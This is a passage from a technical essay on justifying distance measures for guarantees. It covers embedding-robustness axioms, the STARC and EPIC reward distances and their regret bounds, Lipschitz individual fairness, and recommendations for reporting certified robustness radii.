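1. The measure lies between 0 and 1, with higher values for less robust models.
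2. Allowing more edits never makes the model look more robust.
3. The measure is 0 if every edited copy has the original's embedding.
4. The measure is 1 if the embeddings of some set of edited copies add up to zero, so that they point evenly in all directions.
5. Rotating the embedding space changes nothing.

One candidate measure uses the smallest cosine between the embeddings of any two copies, and another uses the largest Euclidean distance between them. Liu and colleagues prove that the Euclidean measure is always the square root of the cosine one, so the two rank models in the same order. Both have every property except the fourth. For example, three embeddings in a plane at 120° to each other add up to zero, but the cosine measure gives them 0.75 and the Euclidean measure gives them 0.87. Liu and colleagues' own measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains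 all the embeddings. It gives the same three embeddings a value of 1 and has all five properties.

In their experiments, they tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, and the main findings agreed whether they used the cosine measure or DivergenceRadius. In theory, the two measures differ only when embeddings are spread evenly in all directions, and this never occurred. Both measures also predicted well how much accuracy a classifier built on the embeddings would lose.

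The five properties also don't single out DivergenceRadius. Its square has all five, even though squaring changes a value of 0.5 to 0.25. A crude measure that is 0 when every copy has the same embedding and 1 otherwise has them too. Axioms like these can rule out a bad measure, but the experiments on accuracy are better evidence that DivergenceRadius is useful.

### The loss to be bounded

A distance is better justified if it is small exactly when the harm is small. Researchers have found such distances for reward functions.

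Developers often train a reward function from data and hope that it resembles the true one. The ℓ2 distance between the two can be a badly misleading check, even though it is the obvious one. Suppose an agent picks one of three answers whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The table compares four learned reward functions with the true one.

| Learned rewards | ℓ2 distance | STARC distance | Worst regret |
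|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 15, 25 | 27.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 17% |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 75% |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.8 | 2 | 100% |

Worst regret is the largest amount of true reward an agent can lose by switching to a policy that the learned function rates at least as highly as the current one. The table gives it as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. The learned function with the largest ℓ2 distance is harmless because it ranks all policies correctly.

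The third column comes from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, who define a family of distances in three steps:

1. Remove every part of the reward that can't affect how policies rank. In the table, this means subtracting the average reward.
2. Divide the result by its norm, so that multiplying all rewards by 10 makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

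In sequential decision problems, the first step removes potential shaping, which rewards the agent for entering a promising state and takes the reward back when it leaves. It also removes differences in how a reward is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the expected reward stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every distance d in this family has positive constants L and U for which

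L · d ≤ worst regret ≤ U · d.

The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented by a list of how often it makes each transition between states, with later transitions discounted. Its expected reward is the inner product of this list with the reward function, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of policies. If the true and learned directions differ by a small angle, an agent can move at right angles to the learned one, which leaves the learned reward unchanged but lowers the true reward roughly in proportion to the angle. The set of possible policies extends far enough in every relevant direction to make some loss unavoidable, but the set is bounded, so the loss is too. All distances in the family are equivalent to this angle.

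Any other distance d′ that gives both upper and lower bounds on regret is therefore bi-Lipschitz equivalent to d. If L · d ≤ regret and regret ≤ U′ · d′, then d ≤ (U′/L) · d′, and swapping the roles of d and d′ gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions.

EPIC, the earlier distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), lacks these two bounds. It removes potential shaping and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and a fair coin then adds or subtracts 10 points. The true reward also gives 1 point for pressing the left button. The next table compares two learned reward functions with the true reward. EPIC ranges from 0 to 1,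 and this version of STARC ranges from 0 to 2.

| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coin payments, 1 point for the right button | 0.05 | 2 | 100% |
| Coin payments reversed, 1 point for the left button | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

EPIC depends mostly on the coin, which the agent can't influence. It does give an upper bound on regret, but the bound is relative to the overall size of the rewards. A loss of 1 point is small compared with rewards of 10, even though 1 point is all the agent could have gained by its choice.

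EPIC's behaviour makes more sense if the environment may change. If the agent later gets a button that biases the coin, the second learned reward becomes disastrous. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* also points out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments all policies get the same return. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so its guarantee may not hold if the environment starts responding differently to actions.

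In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC correlated with regret at 0.78 and a comparable STARC distance at 0.86. Using ℓ1 instead of ℓ2 in the last two steps raised the STARC correlation to 0.87. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls the improvement over EPIC marginal and objects that estimating the values this STARC distance needs can take about as much computation as training a policy.

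The constants L and U are another weakness. The proof shows that they exist for each finite environment, but they may be far apart, and equivalence up to a constant can leave a guarantee worthless, as it did when converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ on large images. Estimates of the distance can also be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two reward functions whose true distance was 0, though the estimates still put all the reward functions in the expected order.

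Computing a reward function's distance from the true reward also requires knowing the true reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends these distances for data that include the true rewards, where they avoid the need to train a policy. This makes them useful for testing a reward-learning method on known tasks, but less useful for certifying a reward function when nobody can write down the true reward.

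Two-sided bounds of this kind are rare. The chaining argument works for any harm, so the difficulty is finding a distance that has both bounds and can be computed without already knowing the harm. For image labels, computing a distance that tracks the harm exactly would require a perfect classifier.

Knowledge of the loss can partly justify the choice of a distance between probability distributions. An engineer who knows only that the loss lies between 0 and 1 can't bound the change in expected loss more tightly than total variation does, because for some such loss the change equals the total variation distance. The 1-Wasserstein bound is likewise the tightest available when the engineer knows only the loss's Lipschitz constant, but the ground cost still needs its own justification.

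### Public decision

Some distances concern how institutions should treat people, and neither physics nor mathematics can supply them. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues define individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. A decision rule M gives each person x a probability distribution M(x) over outcomes, and it is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every two people x and y.

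D can be total variation, while d measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart under d, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. This is a Lipschitz condition with a constant of 1, and what it guarantees depends on d. If d is 1 between any two people, every rule counts as fair, and if d is always 0, a bank has to give everyone the same chance of approval.

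The metric also limits how well the condition protects groups. The Wasserstein bound for shifted distributions implies that the average approval rates of two groups can differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the groups, computed with d as the distance between individuals. If the Wasserstein distance is 0.3, a rule can approve one group 30 percentage points more often than the other and still meet the fairness condition for every pair of individuals. A metric based on a biased credit score would pass that bias on to the approval decisions.

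Dwork and colleagues assume that someone supplies the metric d. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Choosing the metric this way gives it a legitimacy that a convention among researchers lacks, but people still have to agree on the distances it assigns.

Later researchers tried to obtain the metric by asking people. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) relies mainly on asking which of two people is more similar to a third, because this is easier to answer than a request for a number. As with DreamSim, these comparisons determine the order of the distances but not their scale, so the method also requires a few numerical answers. In *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues showed people pairs of criminal defendants,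 asked only whether the two deserved the same treatment, and trained a model to respect the answers.

Yes-or-no judgments about who deserves equal treatment can add up to more than anyone intended. If applicants with credit scores of 600 and 601 deserve equal treatment, and so do those with 601 and 602, repeating this step up to 800 gives everyone in the range the same chance. A metric allows small differences to accumulate, but somebody has to decide how much one point is worth. People may also disagree about which facts should count at all, and averaging their answers may produce a number that nobody would defend.

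### What to report with a guarantee

Since each of these justifications has gaps, a developer who publishes a guarantee should give users enough information to judge the distance for themselves. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255.

The report should name the distance and the scale of the data, here ℓ2 on values from 0 to 1, and explain why the developer chose that distance. "Earlier papers used it" is an acceptable reason if the aim is comparison, and users can then see that nobody has matched the distance to their application.

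The radius should be stated in units that a user can picture. Here, 108/255 is enough to change one of the 3,072 values by 42% of its range, or all of them by just under two 8-bit steps each. Few people can judge a limit of 0.08 nats on a language model's KL divergence, so it helps to explain that an action with a probability of one in a million could become as common as one in a hundred.

Examples at the boundary show whether the ball is too large. Random examples are not enough, because a random change to an image usually looks like noise. Anyone justifying a distance should search for the most meaningful change that the radius allows and ask people to label the result, as Tramèr and colleagues did with their hand-made digits. For text, that change may be a single added "not".

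Finally, the report should give results under rival distances. Some follow from the original certificate at no cost, and a blank result is informative too. For the CIFAR-10 network, the same 55.8% of images have these guarantees:

| Kind of change | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|
| ℓ1 | a total change of 0.42 |
| ℓ∞ | 1.95/255 for every value |
| ℓ0 | nothing, since one value can change by 1 |
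| Shifting the picture by one pixel | nothing, for most images |

When converting a guarantee to the rival distance yields little or nothing, the developer can attack the model under that distance and report the remaining accuracy, labelled as a test result. The label matters because a network can withstand far more ℓ∞ attacks than its converted ℓ2 certificates prove.
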